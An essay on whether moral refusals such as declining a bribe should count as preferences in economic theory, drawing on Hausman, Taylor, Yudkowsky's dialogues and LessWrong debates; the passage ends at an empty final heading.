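# Moral choice and the language of preference

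## What a preference is, in everyday speech and in formal theory

In economics and decision theory, to prefer one alternative to another is to rank it higher. Economists use such rankings to explain and predict choices, and philosophers use them in theories of rationality, welfare and morality. In conversation, most people use "preference" for what they like, but an economist may also speak of a preference for keeping a promise or for taking no part in a killing. Critics object that this usage treats a moral refusal like a taste in ice cream, and so loses whatever makes the refusal moral. Defenders answer that a ranking records only the order in which a person places the alternatives and leaves her reasons open.

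A small example shows what the two sides disagree about. At lunch Ana picks strawberry ice cream over vanilla. That afternoon a client offers her 5,000 euros to sign a safety certificate that she knows to be false, and she refuses. With the sign ≻ for "ranks above", an economist can write both choices in the same form:

strawberry ≻ vanilla

refusing, without the 5,000 euros ≻ signing, with the 5,000 euros

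Hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first line a preference. Many people would hesitate over the second.

### The narrow sense and the broad sense

In everyday English, the word "preference" covers several concepts, four of which the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman separates in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012). When he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he is comparing how much the dog enjoys each. A politician who states a preference for one health policy over another is judging which policy is better, regardless of her own enjoyment. "Racial preferences" in hiring favour members of some group by giving them a better chance, and an employer can favour people without liking them more or thinking them superior. A waiter who asks whether a customer would prefer soup or salad only wants to know which to bring.

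In the narrow sense, a preference is a liking or a taste, such as Ana's for strawberry, which is close to a comparison of enjoyment. In the broad sense, a preference is any ranking of alternatives that guides choice, whatever its source, including moral motives. Ana's refusal of the money reflects a preference in the broad sense, even if she would have enjoyed it a good deal.

Economists once meant something closer to the narrow sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they largely agreed until about 1900 that people decide by seeking pleasure. They called this pleasure "utility", and to prefer one thing to another was to get more utility from it. Vilfredo Pareto then argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should study only how people rank things. The ranking became the basic notion, and utility became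 a way to represent it in numbers.

### What the formal theory assumes

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce the ranking with an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, a person ticks one of three boxes: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard them as equally desirable. There is no box for "I slightly prefer x" or "I love x and hate y". The model therefore leaves out intensity of feeling, which matters for anyone who wants to say that Ana's refusal is much weightier than her choice of dessert.

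The answers form a preference relation if they meet two conditions. *Completeness* requires an answer for every pair, which can be that the two things are equally desirable but not that they can't be compared. This is more demanding than it looks, since a person may have no idea whether she would prefer the death of two acquaintances or the death of one friend, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia. *Transitivity* requires that if Ana ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z. A standard argument for transitivity is that someone who ranks x above y, y above z and z above x would pay a small fee each time to swap what she has for the thing she ranks above it, and would end up with what she started with and less money.

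People's answers about what they prefer are often not transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers 36 questions about pairs of holiday packages, and only 15 per cent of the roughly 1,300 who responded by April 2018 gave fully transitive answers. A quarter of respondents were intransitive about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same weekend with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone saw that those two were equal, yet the order still changed how people compared each of them with the third. This can be read as evidence against the theory as a description of people. It is weaker evidence against transitivity as a standard, because people can break a sound rule by mistake, as they do in long division.

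Economists rely on two more assumptions that they seldom list as axioms, which Hausman sets out in a textbook chapter, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. *Context independence* means that a person ranks x and y the same way regardless of the setting or the other options available. Ordinary good manners violate this assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were an orange beside it. The usual solution is to describe the options more finely, so that "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking one of two pieces" are different options, which Erna ranks differently. Ana's options also need a finer description. She ranks signing a false certificate low, but she signs true ones every week, so she has no fixed attitude to signing certificates as such.

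If a theorist may split options whenever a ranking looks inconsistent, then no ranking can ever be inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The theorist can split x into "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z". The person then prefers the first to y, y to z, and z to the second, which is consistent. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hausman cites on this point, would allow two outcomes to count as different only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. This stops theorists from splitting options at will, but it requires a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, and that judgement is not part of the axioms.

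*Choice determination* is the assumption that a person chooses, from the alternatives she believes are open to her, one that no other outranks. This makes the economist's ranking broad, because if Ana's ranking determines what she does, given her beliefs and constraints, it must reflect everything else that influences her choice, including her scruples and her tastes.

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman makes only modest claims for this account as psychology. A buyer with a short list of cars may come close to a complete and transitive ranking for the few weeks that the decision lasts, but nobody comes close to one over larger and stranger sets of options.

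### What the numbers mean

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative so that the preferred alternative gets the higher number. In symbols, with ≽ for "ranks at least as high as", u is a utility function for a person's ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Hausman suggests picturing a person who writes the alternatives on a sheet of lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She then numbers the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. An alternative's utility is the number of its line. Since that number only marks a position on a list, utility isn't something a person can want or save up, as people once supposed pleasure was.

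Suppose Ana ranks four ways her day might go, and the certificate matters more to her than the ice cream. Here are two utility functions for her ranking.

| Ana's day | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry; refuses to sign | 4 | 1,000 |
| Vanilla; refuses to sign | 3 | 999 |
| Strawberry; signs for 5,000 euros | 2 | 2 |
| Vanilla; signs for 5,000 euros | 1 | 1 |

The functions u and v contain exactly the same information, namely the order of the four rows. The large drop in v comes where Ana would sign, but that does not make v more accurate than u. The numbering 1,000, 3, 2, 1 is just as correct, and it puts the large drop between two flavours of ice cream. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that applying any increasing function to a utility function gives another utility function for the same ranking. These functions are called "ordinal" because only the order of their numbers has meaning. In expected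 utility theory, which adds rankings of gambles, the gaps between the numbers also have meaning.

Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set can be represented by a utility function. To prove this, we can assign 1 to the lowest-ranked alternatives, 2 to the next lowest, and so on until every alternative has a number. (This proof shows that a contrary remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a slip.) A utility function can fail to exist only when the set is infinite, and a further condition, continuity, guarantees one for the usual ranges of goods.

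### Three readings of "prefers"

Saying that Ana prefers to refuse could mean that she chooses to refuse, that she expects to be better off if she refuses, or that she ranks refusing above the alternatives after taking everything into account.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the first reading in 1938, hoping to rid economics of unobservable mental states. It became a definition, known as *revealed preference*: a person prefers x to y if and only if she sometimes chooses x when y is available and never chooses y when x is available. A theorem supports this definition. Ana's choices are consistent if, whenever she chooses x from a set containing y, she never chooses y from another set containing both without also choosing x. If her choices from all the relevant sets are consistent, then there is a complete and transitive ranking that yields exactly those choices.

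Hausman accepts the theorem but rejects the definition, on two main grounds. First, people have preferences about matters that are not theirs to choose. Ana would rather her colleagues did not sign false certificates either. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy has to decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. Any analysis of his decision must assume that he prefers her acceptance to her refusal, though only she can choose between them. A defender may appeal instead to what people *would* choose if they could, but hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than mental states, and the definition was adopted to make preferences observable.

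The second ground is that people choose under false beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so by the definition he preferred death to eloping. Similarly, if the client had deceived Ana into thinking the certificate was true, she would have signed it, and her choice would have "revealed" a preference she does not have, for signing a false certificate. These objections seem decisive against choice as the *meaning* of preference, but choices can still be evidence of preference, which is all that many economists intend when they use Samuelson's phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a more recent defence, from Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh among others, that economists often have good practical reasons to ignore what lies behind a choice.

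The second reading, on which preferring x means expecting to be better off with x, fits the ice cream example well enough but the certificate example badly. Ana may refuse even though she expects to end the day 5,000 euros poorer, with an angry client and no good feeling to make up for it. Perhaps guilt would have spoiled the money for her, but that is a further claim about Ana that needs evidence. It does not follow from her having ranked refusal first. The axioms don't settle the matter either, since a person could satisfy all of them while steadily pursuing her own ruin.

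Hausman calls a preference on the third reading a *total comparative evaluation*, a ranking that takes in every consideration the person finds relevant. A partial evaluation ranks by only one consideration. In Hausman's example, Margaret Thatcher might oppose state health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones, and she has a total evaluation once she has settled the conflict. A total ranking can still rest on a whim or a mistake. Hausman holds that this is what economists mostly mean by preference. He had already argued for a single concept of this kind in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), treating the various motives as its causes. Erik Angner disagrees in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018). He denies that preferences in economics are such judgements and thinks that economists can manage without any explicit definition.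 Both of Ana's choices express preferences on the third reading, but perhaps only one does on the second.

### Two things "represent" can mean

When Osborne and Rubinstein write that a utility function *represents* a person's preferences, they mean that its numbers rank every pair of options as she does. They add that she need not have used any such function to arrive at her ranking. Outside textbooks, people often use "represent" to mean that the model also captures her reasons for ranking or choosing as she does. A model can match her ranking without capturing her reasons, even when nothing moral is at stake.

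One of their examples shows how a formula can rank a person's options correctly but misdescribe her thinking. A cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats. A woman wants to sit as far back as possible, and she cares about being further to the left, near the exit, only when choosing between seats in the same row. If r is the row, counted from the screen, and c is the column, counted from the left, then the function u = 50r − c + 1 numbers the 2,000 seats from 1 to 2,000 in her order of preference. But the formula is wrong as an account of her thinking. It treats sitting one row further back as worth being fifty columns further from the exit, when she would move any number of columns from the exit to sit one row further back. No choice of seat in this cinema could reveal the error, but a choice in a cinema with 60 columns could. There, the formula ranks the leftmost seat of row 1 (50 points) above the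 rightmost seat of row 2 (41 points), but she would take the seat in row 2.

Philosophers also use "represent" in both ways when discussing moral theories. A ranking of outcomes can match a theory's verdicts on which acts are right and wrong whether or not it also gives the theory's grounds for them.

Ana's case has the same structure. A colleague who receives the same offer might also refuse, but because she thinks the risk of prosecution outweighs the 5,000 euros. Both women rank refusing above signing, so assigning 2 to refusing and 1 to signing fits them both. An offer with no risk of discovery would probably distinguish them, because the colleague would sign. The two have the same utility function until someone makes that offer or asks them why they refused.

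## The objection: refusing to do wrong is not a strong liking

Ana and her colleague fit the same utility function, but most people would say that only Ana refuses on moral grounds. Critics of the single vocabulary think that calling her refusal a preference hides this difference.

Participants on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and ethics, had this dispute in blunt terms. One preferred strawberry ice cream to vanilla, and also preferred not to design gas chambers with a higher throughput. They considered the two preferences similar in kind and saw nothing more to say about either. An opponent replied that nothing important would change if someone suddenly started liking vanilla, but that someone who started liking gas chambers would become a person their old self would hate. The first participant agreed that the aversion to gas chambers was strong and that people want others to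 share it, but asked what anyone gained by putting it in a separate category. The answer was that strength is irrelevant, because people can strongly hold a preference they shouldn't hold at all, just as they can fervently believe something false.

The exchange runs together four claims about moral concerns:

- They outweigh other concerns by more than strength.
- Losing them would turn a person into someone she now rejects.
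- They answer to reasons, and the bare fact that a person has them does not justify them.
- They make demands on other people.

Ana's taste for strawberry has none of these features, and her refusal to sign the false certificate seems to have all of them. But some attachments that are not especially moral may have them too. Suppose Ana is happily married to Marc, and her friend Lena has devoted her life to the cello. If Ana's refusal shares a feature with her marriage or with Lena's vocation, that feature may separate commitments from tastes, but it can't be what makes a commitment moral.

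### Prices and refusals

Ana would probably switch to vanilla if someone paid her a euro. She doesn't see her refusal to sign as a move in a negotiation, so a client who comes back with 6,000 euros has misunderstood her. If her refusal were a liking of the same sort, only much stronger, some sum above 5,000 euros should buy her signature.

Critics can add that Ana weighs a bribe differently from a discount. When she picks strawberry although vanilla is cheaper, the lower price is still a reason to pick vanilla, and a bigger discount would be a stronger one. She may wish she had the 5,000 euros, which would have repaired her roof, but she need not think that the size of a bribe affects whether she should accept it.

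This is a fair description of many moral refusals, but it doesn't fit all moral concerns, because some are slight. If Ana has promised to return a book today, heavy rain may be reason enough to wait until tomorrow, even though keeping a promise is a moral matter and staying dry is not. Some concerns that aren't moral also can't be outweighed by money. If a stranger offered Ana 5,000 euros to leave Marc, she would refuse, whatever the amount.

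Perhaps Ana would sign for five million. That would show that her scruples have a limit, but not that a large enough fee makes signing right. Critics who say that no sum could be enough are claiming *lexical priority* for moral concerns, meaning that no amount of a lower consideration outweighs even the smallest difference in a higher one. This is probably too flattering as a description of real people. But the critics' real concern is whether Ana ought to sign, which is a separate question from how hard it is to persuade her.

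### The ray that changes what a person values

*What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* (lukeprog, 2011) asked members of LessWrong to explain the views of Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays on ethics had appeared there. In the comments, a user called orthonormal offered a thought experiment about becoming someone else, in which an alien ray gun swaps a person's feelings about two things and leaves her other values alone. Orthonormal would not be much bothered by a ray that swapped liquorice jelly beans with buttered-popcorn ones, but would run from one that swapped the autonomy of individuals with their uniformity. If there were no escape, orthonormal would take extreme steps beforehand to stop the new preferences from having large effects on the world. Orthonormal concluded that calling both kinds of thing "preferences" suggests that neither really matters.

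Ana would react the same way. She might not mind a ray that made her prefer vanilla, but if she knew a ray was about to make her happy to sign false certificates, she might ask a colleague to lock up her official stamp.

Other commenters under lukeprog's post tried to explain the difference without appealing to morality. Matt_Simpson suggested that people value jelly beans only for the pleasure of eating them, so the ray's victim loses nothing, because the pleasure moves along with the preference. A commenter called endoself considered a ray that changes only the preference, making endoself choose vanilla ice cream while still enjoying chocolate more. That ray would be unwelcome even though only ice cream was at stake. Dorikka distinguished caring about a state of one's own mind, which the new flavour produces as well as the old one did, from caring about a state of the world, such as whether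 anyone gets raped.

Dorikka's explanation seems right, but it applies to much more than morality. A lifelong football supporter wants her club to win, not just the pleasure of believing it has won. She therefore has a reason to dodge a ray that would make her support its rivals.

One commenter, TheOtherDave, gave a more serious example from his own marriage. The original comment had grouped sexual preference with jelly beans. TheOtherDave said he would probably have agreed twenty years earlier, when he had just broken up with his girlfriend and had not yet started dating the man he later married. Now he would flee from a ray that made him heterosexual, because it would take away much of his marriage's value to him. He doubted that there was any fixed fact about which of his preferences were worth fleeing to protect. In reply, orthonormal conceded that sexual preference had been a poor example,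 and would also flee from that ray if in a serious relationship.

A critic may answer that Ana would mourn a future self who no longer loved Marc but condemn one who signed false certificates. That sounds true, but she would condemn the second because she already thinks signing them is wrong. Her reaction to the ray shows that she has a moral objection but doesn't explain what makes it moral. Nor is the reaction a reliable guide to right and wrong. Someone brought up to believe that working on Sundays is wicked would once have run from a ray that made her willing to do it, but twenty years later she may be glad she changed her mind.

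### Reasons that outlast the preference

Yudkowsky had written about a similar change of preferences in a dialogue, *Is Morality Given?* (2008). One speaker, Obert, thinks morality is more than preference, and the other, Subhan, disagrees. Yudkowsky warns that neither speaks for him. Obert imagines a pill that makes him prefer to commit murder. He maintains that murder would still be wrong, even if another intervention changed what he believed to be right.

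Elsewhere, Yudkowsky explained the difference in terms of justification. Any judgement depends on the mind of the person who makes it, in the sense that her brain has to produce it. He wrote that a personal preference also depends on her state of mind for its justification, whereas most goods do not.

If someone asks Ana why she ordered strawberry, "I like it" is a complete answer, and if she stopped liking it she would have no reason to order it. If the client asks why she won't sign the lift's certificate, she can tell him that the brakes have worn thin and that the people in the building will trust what she signs. Both facts would still be true if she lost all her scruples. It would be strange to tell him that she strongly prefers not to sign, since he strongly prefers that she does.

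One reader of Yudkowsky's remark objected that arguments about ice cream also cite facts about the ice cream rather than about anyone's mind. To persuade a friend to choose rocky road over almond praline, we tell him that rocky road contains walnuts. We don't add that he prefers walnuts to almonds, although the argument works only because he does. Similarly, Ana's argument about the brakes may well persuade only people who already care about the residents. But if the friend stops liking walnuts, our argument for rocky road fails, whereas few people would say that the case against certifying the lift fails when someone stops caring who gets hurt.

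Defenders of preference have a better reply, which came up in the discussion under lukeprog's post. Yudkowsky argued there that a man named Gary would refuse a pill to change his preferences, because Gary cares about things like fairness and the pill would not change what is right. A commenter, wedrifid, pointed out that Gary would refuse the pill even if he cared only about satisfying his current preferences, since taking it would make that less likely. Another commenter, Pfft, suggested asking Gary whether he would want his parents to have given him the pill when he was a child. Presumably he wouldn't. Wedrifid replied that a person can want something to happen regardless of what she is like at the time. Ana, for example, can want herself to leave the certificate unsigned even in situations where she would have no scruples.

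So a ranking can reproduce the verdict that signing would be wrong even if Ana didn't mind doing it. This is a success for the language of preference, and refusing a pill therefore proves little. But the ranking doesn't include the reason for the verdict. Ana ranks the situations that way because people could die in the lift, and anyone checking whether her ranking is right would have to inspect the lift.

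Subhan also argues more generally that morality rests on preference. Someone who found a stone tablet commanding murder, with no justification, could reasonably ask why she should obey it. Subhan thinks she could ask the same about God's commands, a trend in the universe or the structure of logic. Whichever she follows, the decision to follow it is hers, and he concludes that the preference is hers too. Obert replies that this doesn't follow, because although it may be his decision to be moral, the morality he decides to follow need not consist of his preferences. Obert seems to be right about this step. Similarly, an engineer has to decide which calculations to trust, but her decision doesn't make them correct.

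Subhan does better when he asks how Obert knows any of this. Natural selection explains why people love their children and prefer happiness to pain. If morality had nothing to do with human nature, it would be a remarkable coincidence that it recommends what people evolved to want. Obert suggests that people were lucky enough to evolve desires that match morality, but admits that this isn't very plausible. He is left saying that his view gives better moral answers, but that Subhan's fits more easily into a universe of quarks.

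The two sides in the argument about gas chambers reached a similar point. One side said that experiments can test whether a belief is true, and asked what could test whether someone *should* hold a preference. The other suggested reasoning about it. Ana can at least reason about her refusal. If she learned that the document was a prop for a film, she would sign it without a qualm, because she would no longer have a reason to refuse. It is hard to think of a discovery that would correct her taste for strawberry in the same way. But this reasoning starts from things Ana already cares about, so it doesn't tell her how to settle a disagreement with someone who cares about none of them.

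Reasons can also support or undermine a vocation. Lena can say what is good about a piece of music, and can come to think that she has overrated a composer. This is less clear with love. Marc's kindness and his jokes are reasons for Ana to love him, but she would not be making a mistake if she stopped, and other people are not making a mistake if they never love him.

The appeal to reasons is therefore a strong objection to treating Ana's refusal as a preference in the narrow sense. It is a weaker objection to the broad sense, because Ana's total comparative evaluation already includes the worn brakes. Preference in the broad sense leaves open whether what a person finds relevant is what ought to decide the matter.

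### Demands on other people

Ana thinks that her colleague should refuse the client too, and that the client should never have asked. She would not have minded if either had ordered vanilla. Yudkowsky illustrates the contrast with a pie. Someone who says "I want the pie" reports a wish, but someone who says "It is right that I should get the pie" implies that anyone who keeps it from her is at fault. People who make opposite demands also seem to contradict each other, unlike people who order different flavours.

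A defender of preference can try to capture this by including preferences about what other people prefer. The participant who compared gas chambers to ice cream also preferred that *other people* prefer not to design gas chambers. But many preferences about other people involve no demand. Ana's neighbour would like every house in the street to be white, and he may care about this a great deal, but he doesn't think the owner of the green house has wronged him. If he did, he would be making a moral claim, however implausible, rather than expressing a taste in houses.

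A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogues proposed a different account, based on game theory, in which someone who says "X is the right thing to do" is warning others that he will treat them as people who can't be relied on to cooperate if they don't do X. This would explain why wrongdoing provokes indignation, and why people worry about what their group will do to them. It would also explain why nobody can change what is right by deciding to, since the practice works only if everyone judges actions by the same standard.

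This theory is attractive as an account of where moral talk came from, but less convincing as an account of what a demand is, because the client can issue warnings too. He might tell Ana that no firm in the city will hire her again if she keeps making difficulties. Even if every firm complied and everyone in the trade blamed her for letting them down, most people would think she had done nothing wrong. When Ana says that her colleague ought to refuse, she means that the colleague has a reason to refuse whether or not signing carries a penalty.

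Morality is not the only source of demands on other people. Ana expects fidelity from Marc, and Lena expects the other members of her quartet to practise. Each expects this only of people who have taken on a certain role, not of strangers, but etiquette and the law make demands on strangers too. Some moral commitments, on the other hand, demand nothing of others. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may think it the best thing she ever did without thinking that people who don't donate are at fault.

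### Taylor on weak and strong evaluation

Ana's refusal is much more like a marriage or a vocation than a taste. The philosopher Charles Taylor drew a similar distinction in his essay *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), where he described two ways that people evaluate their own desires.

In *weak evaluation*, a person considers only what she wants more, or how to fit her desires together. Someone who is hungry but also wants to swim may put off lunch so that she can do both. Someone choosing between a holiday in the north and one in the south may find, after thinking about it, that she just feels like going south. In *strong evaluation*, a person judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy, regardless of how strong they are. She may refuse to act out of spite because she thinks spite is base, or resist the urge to run away because running would be cowardly.

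According to Taylor, weak and strong evaluators differ in why they give up a desire. For a weak evaluator, wanting something is enough to make it good, and she gives up a desire only when it happens to conflict with something she wants more. She might have to choose between lunch and a swim, for example, but she could have both if the pool stayed open all day. A strong evaluator can reject a desire even when it conflicts with nothing else she wants. She also understands courage partly by contrast with cowardice, so no change to the timetable would let her be brave and also do the cowardly thing.

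A man who is trying to eat less cake may calculate that the pleasure isn't worth the damage to his health, or he may feel that his greed degrades him and want to be someone with more self-control. Taylor thinks that these are different ways for the man to understand himself, and that translating his sense of degradation into a sum of satisfactions would change what the struggle is about.

This distinction separates Ana from the colleague who fears prosecution. The colleague's evaluation is weak, since she would happily take the money if she could keep her freedom. Ana thinks it would be shabby to want money on those terms, and she would think so even if there were no risk.

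Taylor's essay also contains an answer to Subhan's view that every standard comes down to a decision to follow it. Taylor discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must either stay with his ailing mother or join the French Resistance. If the young man's own choice created the claims on him, he could escape the dilemma by declaring that one of them had lapsed. He can't, because he recognises both claims before he chooses. This is good evidence about how the young man experiences his choice, but Subhan could accept it and still say that both claims come from preferences the young man already has.

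One objection to Taylor is that moral judgement need not be about one's own desires. Ana may refuse immediately, thinking about the people in the lift and never asking whether her desires are worthy. She seems no less moral for that, and perhaps more so than someone who refuses mainly to avoid being a shabby person. Taylor could answer that she need not put the evaluation into words, since her disgust at the offer already expresses it. But if disgust is enough, it is hard to say which firm refusals do not involve strong evaluation.

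Strong evaluation can also lead people to endorse terrible things. A nineteenth-century army officer might think it cowardly to decline a duel, and despise his own wish to stay alive for his children. He judges his desires by their worth, just as Ana does, and the judgement leads him to shoot a man over an insult. Taylor's distinction explains why neither is choosing the way people choose a dessert. To explain why Ana is right and the officer is wrong, we would have to argue about whether an insult is a reason to shoot someone.

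## The case for calling everything that guides choice a preference

Defenders of the single vocabulary say that Ana's refusal and her taste for strawberry both belong in the ranking that determines what she does, and that a ranking without her morals would get her choices wrong. They can say this without claiming that the two are at all alike.

### Why the ranking includes moral motives

An economist who wants to predict how Ana will answer the client has three things to work with: her preferences, her beliefs, and her constraints, meaning facts about what she is able to choose. If her preferences cover only what she likes, the economist will predict that she signs, since she would like 5,000 euros and believes that a signature will get them. To correct the prediction, the economist has to count her scruples as one of the three. They aren't a constraint, because she is able to sign. They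 aren't a belief about the lift, because an engineer without scruples could know just as much about its brakes. They must therefore belong to her preferences. Hausman (2011), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, states the general principle that nothing competes with preferences in determining choices once we know the person's beliefs and constraints.

Everyday speech often works differently. Someone who says "I'd prefer to stay in bed, but I promised to help Lena move" is setting her preference against her promise. Hausman calls a preference of this kind an *overall* evaluation, because it may combine many considerations but still competes with others, such as duty. A *total* evaluation already includes the promise, along with everything else that bears on the choice. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, he admits that the total sense is at odds with how most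 people outside economics think about choice, but he holds that economists may redefine the word, provided that they say so and stick to the definition. On this definition, Ana can prefer to refuse and still be refusing on principle, because her principle is one of the reasons she ranks refusing first.

In *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, a review of Hausman's book, Lehtinen (2013) finds four arguments in the book for using a single total notion of preference. The notion matches what economists do, it separates what preferences are from what they depend on, it roughly fits ordinary usage, and game theory needs it. The third argument fits poorly with an admission Hausman makes later. Lehtinen gives the most weight to the fourth.

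Suppose Ana and a stranger each hold 10 euros. Without talking, each decides whether to keep the money or pass it to the other, and the organiser doubles whatever they pass. Ana ends up with these amounts:

| | Stranger passes | Stranger keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ana passes | 20 euros | 0 euros |
| Ana keeps | 30 euros | 10 euros |

Ana gets 10 euros more by keeping her money, whatever the stranger does. The same is true for the stranger, so if both care only about their own money, both keep it and get 10 euros each, when they could have had 20 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Many people still cooperate in situations like it.

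If Ana passes, a theorist who treats the euros as her preferences has to say that she chose against them, and can no longer use her preferences to predict what she will do. Hausman answers that a table of euros is only a "game form", which becomes a game once we know how the players rank the four outcomes, everything considered. Perhaps Ana thinks it unfair to keep her money when the stranger has passed his, and so ranks the outcome where both pass above the one where she gets 30 euros. She would still rather keep her 10 euros than be the only one to pass. Then she will pass if she is confident enough that the stranger will, and keep if she expects him to keep. Including her sense of fairness in the ranking gives a definite prediction, which differs from the one the euros alone would give.

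Lehtinen points out a gap in this argument. Preferences and beliefs don't settle what happens in a game without a *solution concept*, a rule for picking out the strategies the players will adopt. A theorist could put moral commitment into that rule instead of the preferences. Lehtinen agrees with Hausman that payoffs should include everything that could motivate the players, but finds it difficult to say whether commitments are best treated as preferences, as constraints or as part of the solution concept. The argument therefore shows that a model of choice has to include moral motives somewhere. Putting them in the preferences is convenient, and Hausman himself describes it as a modelling choice.

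### Weighing a promise against the rain

Ana has promised to return a book, but it is raining heavily. As she decides whether to go, she weighs a moral concern, keeping her promise, against her own comfort. Supporters of this view argue that if she reaches a decision, she must have some ranking that includes both, and that "preference" is a reasonable name for it.

One LessWrong participant suggested that people have several utility functions, some of which would gain from weakening the others, as an urge to procrastinate would gain from a weaker sense of guilt. The participant who had compared ice cream with gas chambers replied that a person still ends up choosing one action, so anyone who wants to predict it must combine the functions somehow. The first participant preferred to think of conflicting desires and a procedure for resolving the conflicts, but agreed that the result was the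 same. The participant who made the ice cream comparison argued similarly with an opponent who insisted on separating morality from preference, saying that if both control behaviour, they disagreed only about whether to call the combination "preference" or "preference and morality".

This argument is persuasive about single decisions, but one decision isn't enough to show a ranking. Ana might return the book in the rain on Monday but stay at home in the same rain on Tuesday because she slept badly. Something settled the conflict each time, but the two choices need not reflect a stable ranking of keeping promises and staying dry.

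Weakness of will causes more trouble. Suppose the client rings at the end of a fourteen-hour day, and Ana signs just to get him off the phone. The next morning she is horrified. If preferences determine choices, she preferred to sign. The participant didn't want to say this, and counted weakness of will as a failure to act purposefully. That seems sensible, but it changes the definition. "Preference" now means whatever motivates Ana when she acts as she really intends to, so to identify her preferences we have to ask which of her motives she endorses. This is close to Taylor's question about which desires she thinks worthy.

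### What a separate label is for

The same participant also made a pragmatic argument. Anyone can invent a distinction between preferences, for example by calling a preference "blort" if we can easily describe it without using the letter "s", and "non-blort" otherwise. Nobody would bother to learn this word, because learning and using a concept takes effort and this one makes nothing clearer. The participant thought that "moral" should also have to be useful enough to justify the effort. Dropping the word would not make anyone more willing to build gas chambers. We would only lose a way of talking about the difference between gas chambers and ice cream, so people who want to keep the word should explain why talking that way is useful.

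The opponent replied that this treats all importance as usefulness for something else, when morality is important in itself. That was a poor answer, because the question was about a word. His better answer was that even nihilists need the concept of morality to say what they disbelieve in, and that social scientists need it to describe how people behave. Knowing that a preference is moral also helps us predict things about the person who has it, while knowing that it is blort does not. If we know that Ana's refusal is moral and her colleague's is prudent, we can predict which of them will sign when nobody is checking, which will be angry to learn that someone else signed, and which will want to know whether anyone still uses the lift.

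The test is fair, and "moral" passes it, but that doesn't mean we need a separate word for what guides Ana's choices. The participant was willing to speak of "moral preferences" and "amoral preferences", and liked a suggestion that moral preferences are the ones worth discussing, since thinking about them can change them. The opponent accepted this too, and had never meant that preferences and morality were disjoint. He objected that calling everything a "preference" doesn't eliminate questions about morality, just as calling everything a "belief" wouldn't eliminate the difference between true and false beliefs.

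In the discussion under lukeprog's post, Orthonormal complained that the word "preferences" makes moral values sound unimportant. TheOtherDave offered a bolder defence of the word, replying that calling this connotation unfortunate begs the question. People sometimes choose words that blur a distinction because they think it ought not to be made. If he noticed that he cared about his doctor's skin colour and didn't endorse caring about it, he might start using language that ignored skin colour to help himself care less. Perhaps "preference" is useful in the same way, because it suggests that the importance of all our values is equally arbitrary and depends on our situation, however intensely we feel about some of them.

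Calling a view a preference would sometimes help. Ana's neighbour, for example, might be easier to live with if he saw his views on green houses that way. But TheOtherDave's own example counts against applying the word to everything. He wants to weaken his concern with skin colour because he thinks he shouldn't have it, and he relies on that judgement to decide which distinctions to blur. If the judgement were as arbitrary as the concern, he would have no better reason to change his language than to keep it.

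### Jill's visit and Tim's chocolate

Many people resist the word "preference" because they suspect that it turns morality into a kind of self-interest. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thinks that everyone is torn between pursuing their own happiness and affirming their moral values. He fears that if we describe both as satisfying preferences, we will conclude that a son who looks after his ageing father does it only to feel better about himself.

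In *Moral Preferences*, Bortolotti and Jefferson (2016) reply that people have preferences about much more than their own pleasure. People want to be more compassionate, for example, or to live in a fairer society, and they fulfil moral commitments partly by satisfying such preferences. Bortolotti and Jefferson answer the charge of hidden selfishness with an argument from David Hume. The son can feel good about helping his father only if he already cares how his father is doing, so the pleasure can't explain his caring. Hume made the same point about fame, which pleases only those who want it. His argument seems right, and it protects the narrow sense of "preference" as well as the broad one, since even someone who *likes* helping may like it because she cares about the person she helps.

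Etzioni also holds that acting morally typically hurts. In one of his examples, a woman whom Bortolotti and Jefferson call Jill would like to see a film but ought to visit a friend in hospital. They ask us to suppose instead that she wants to see her friend more than the film. It would be petty, they say, to think less of her visit because she enjoys it. Sacrifice also isn't peculiar to morality. Tim, for example, would like to stay on the sofa eating chocolate but ought to go to the gym if he wants to stay healthy, and he too feels a glow of satisfaction afterwards. They grant that living up to moral standards often does require sacrifice, and that people tend to overestimate how well they do it.

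The case also draws on evidence from neuroscience that giving to charity activates some of the same brain areas as receiving money. This supports the claim that people find giving rewarding, but it is weak evidence that moral and other motives work alike, since acting on either motive could be rewarding even if the two respond to quite different reasons.

Bortolotti and Jefferson conclude that there is no principled difference between moral goals and others. But their examples show only that the difference does not lie in pain or sacrifice. They say themselves that Tim's "ought" depends on his goals, so if he stopped caring about his health, the reason they give for going to the gym would disappear. But if Jill stopped caring about her friend, most people would think that she still ought to visit, and might think worse of her for needing to be told. In a footnote, they suggest that Etzioni's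 real worry may be that if morality depended on inclination, a person who didn't care about others would have no reason to behave morally. Hume's argument doesn't answer this worry, because it is about people who do care.

### Whether "she preferred it" explains anything

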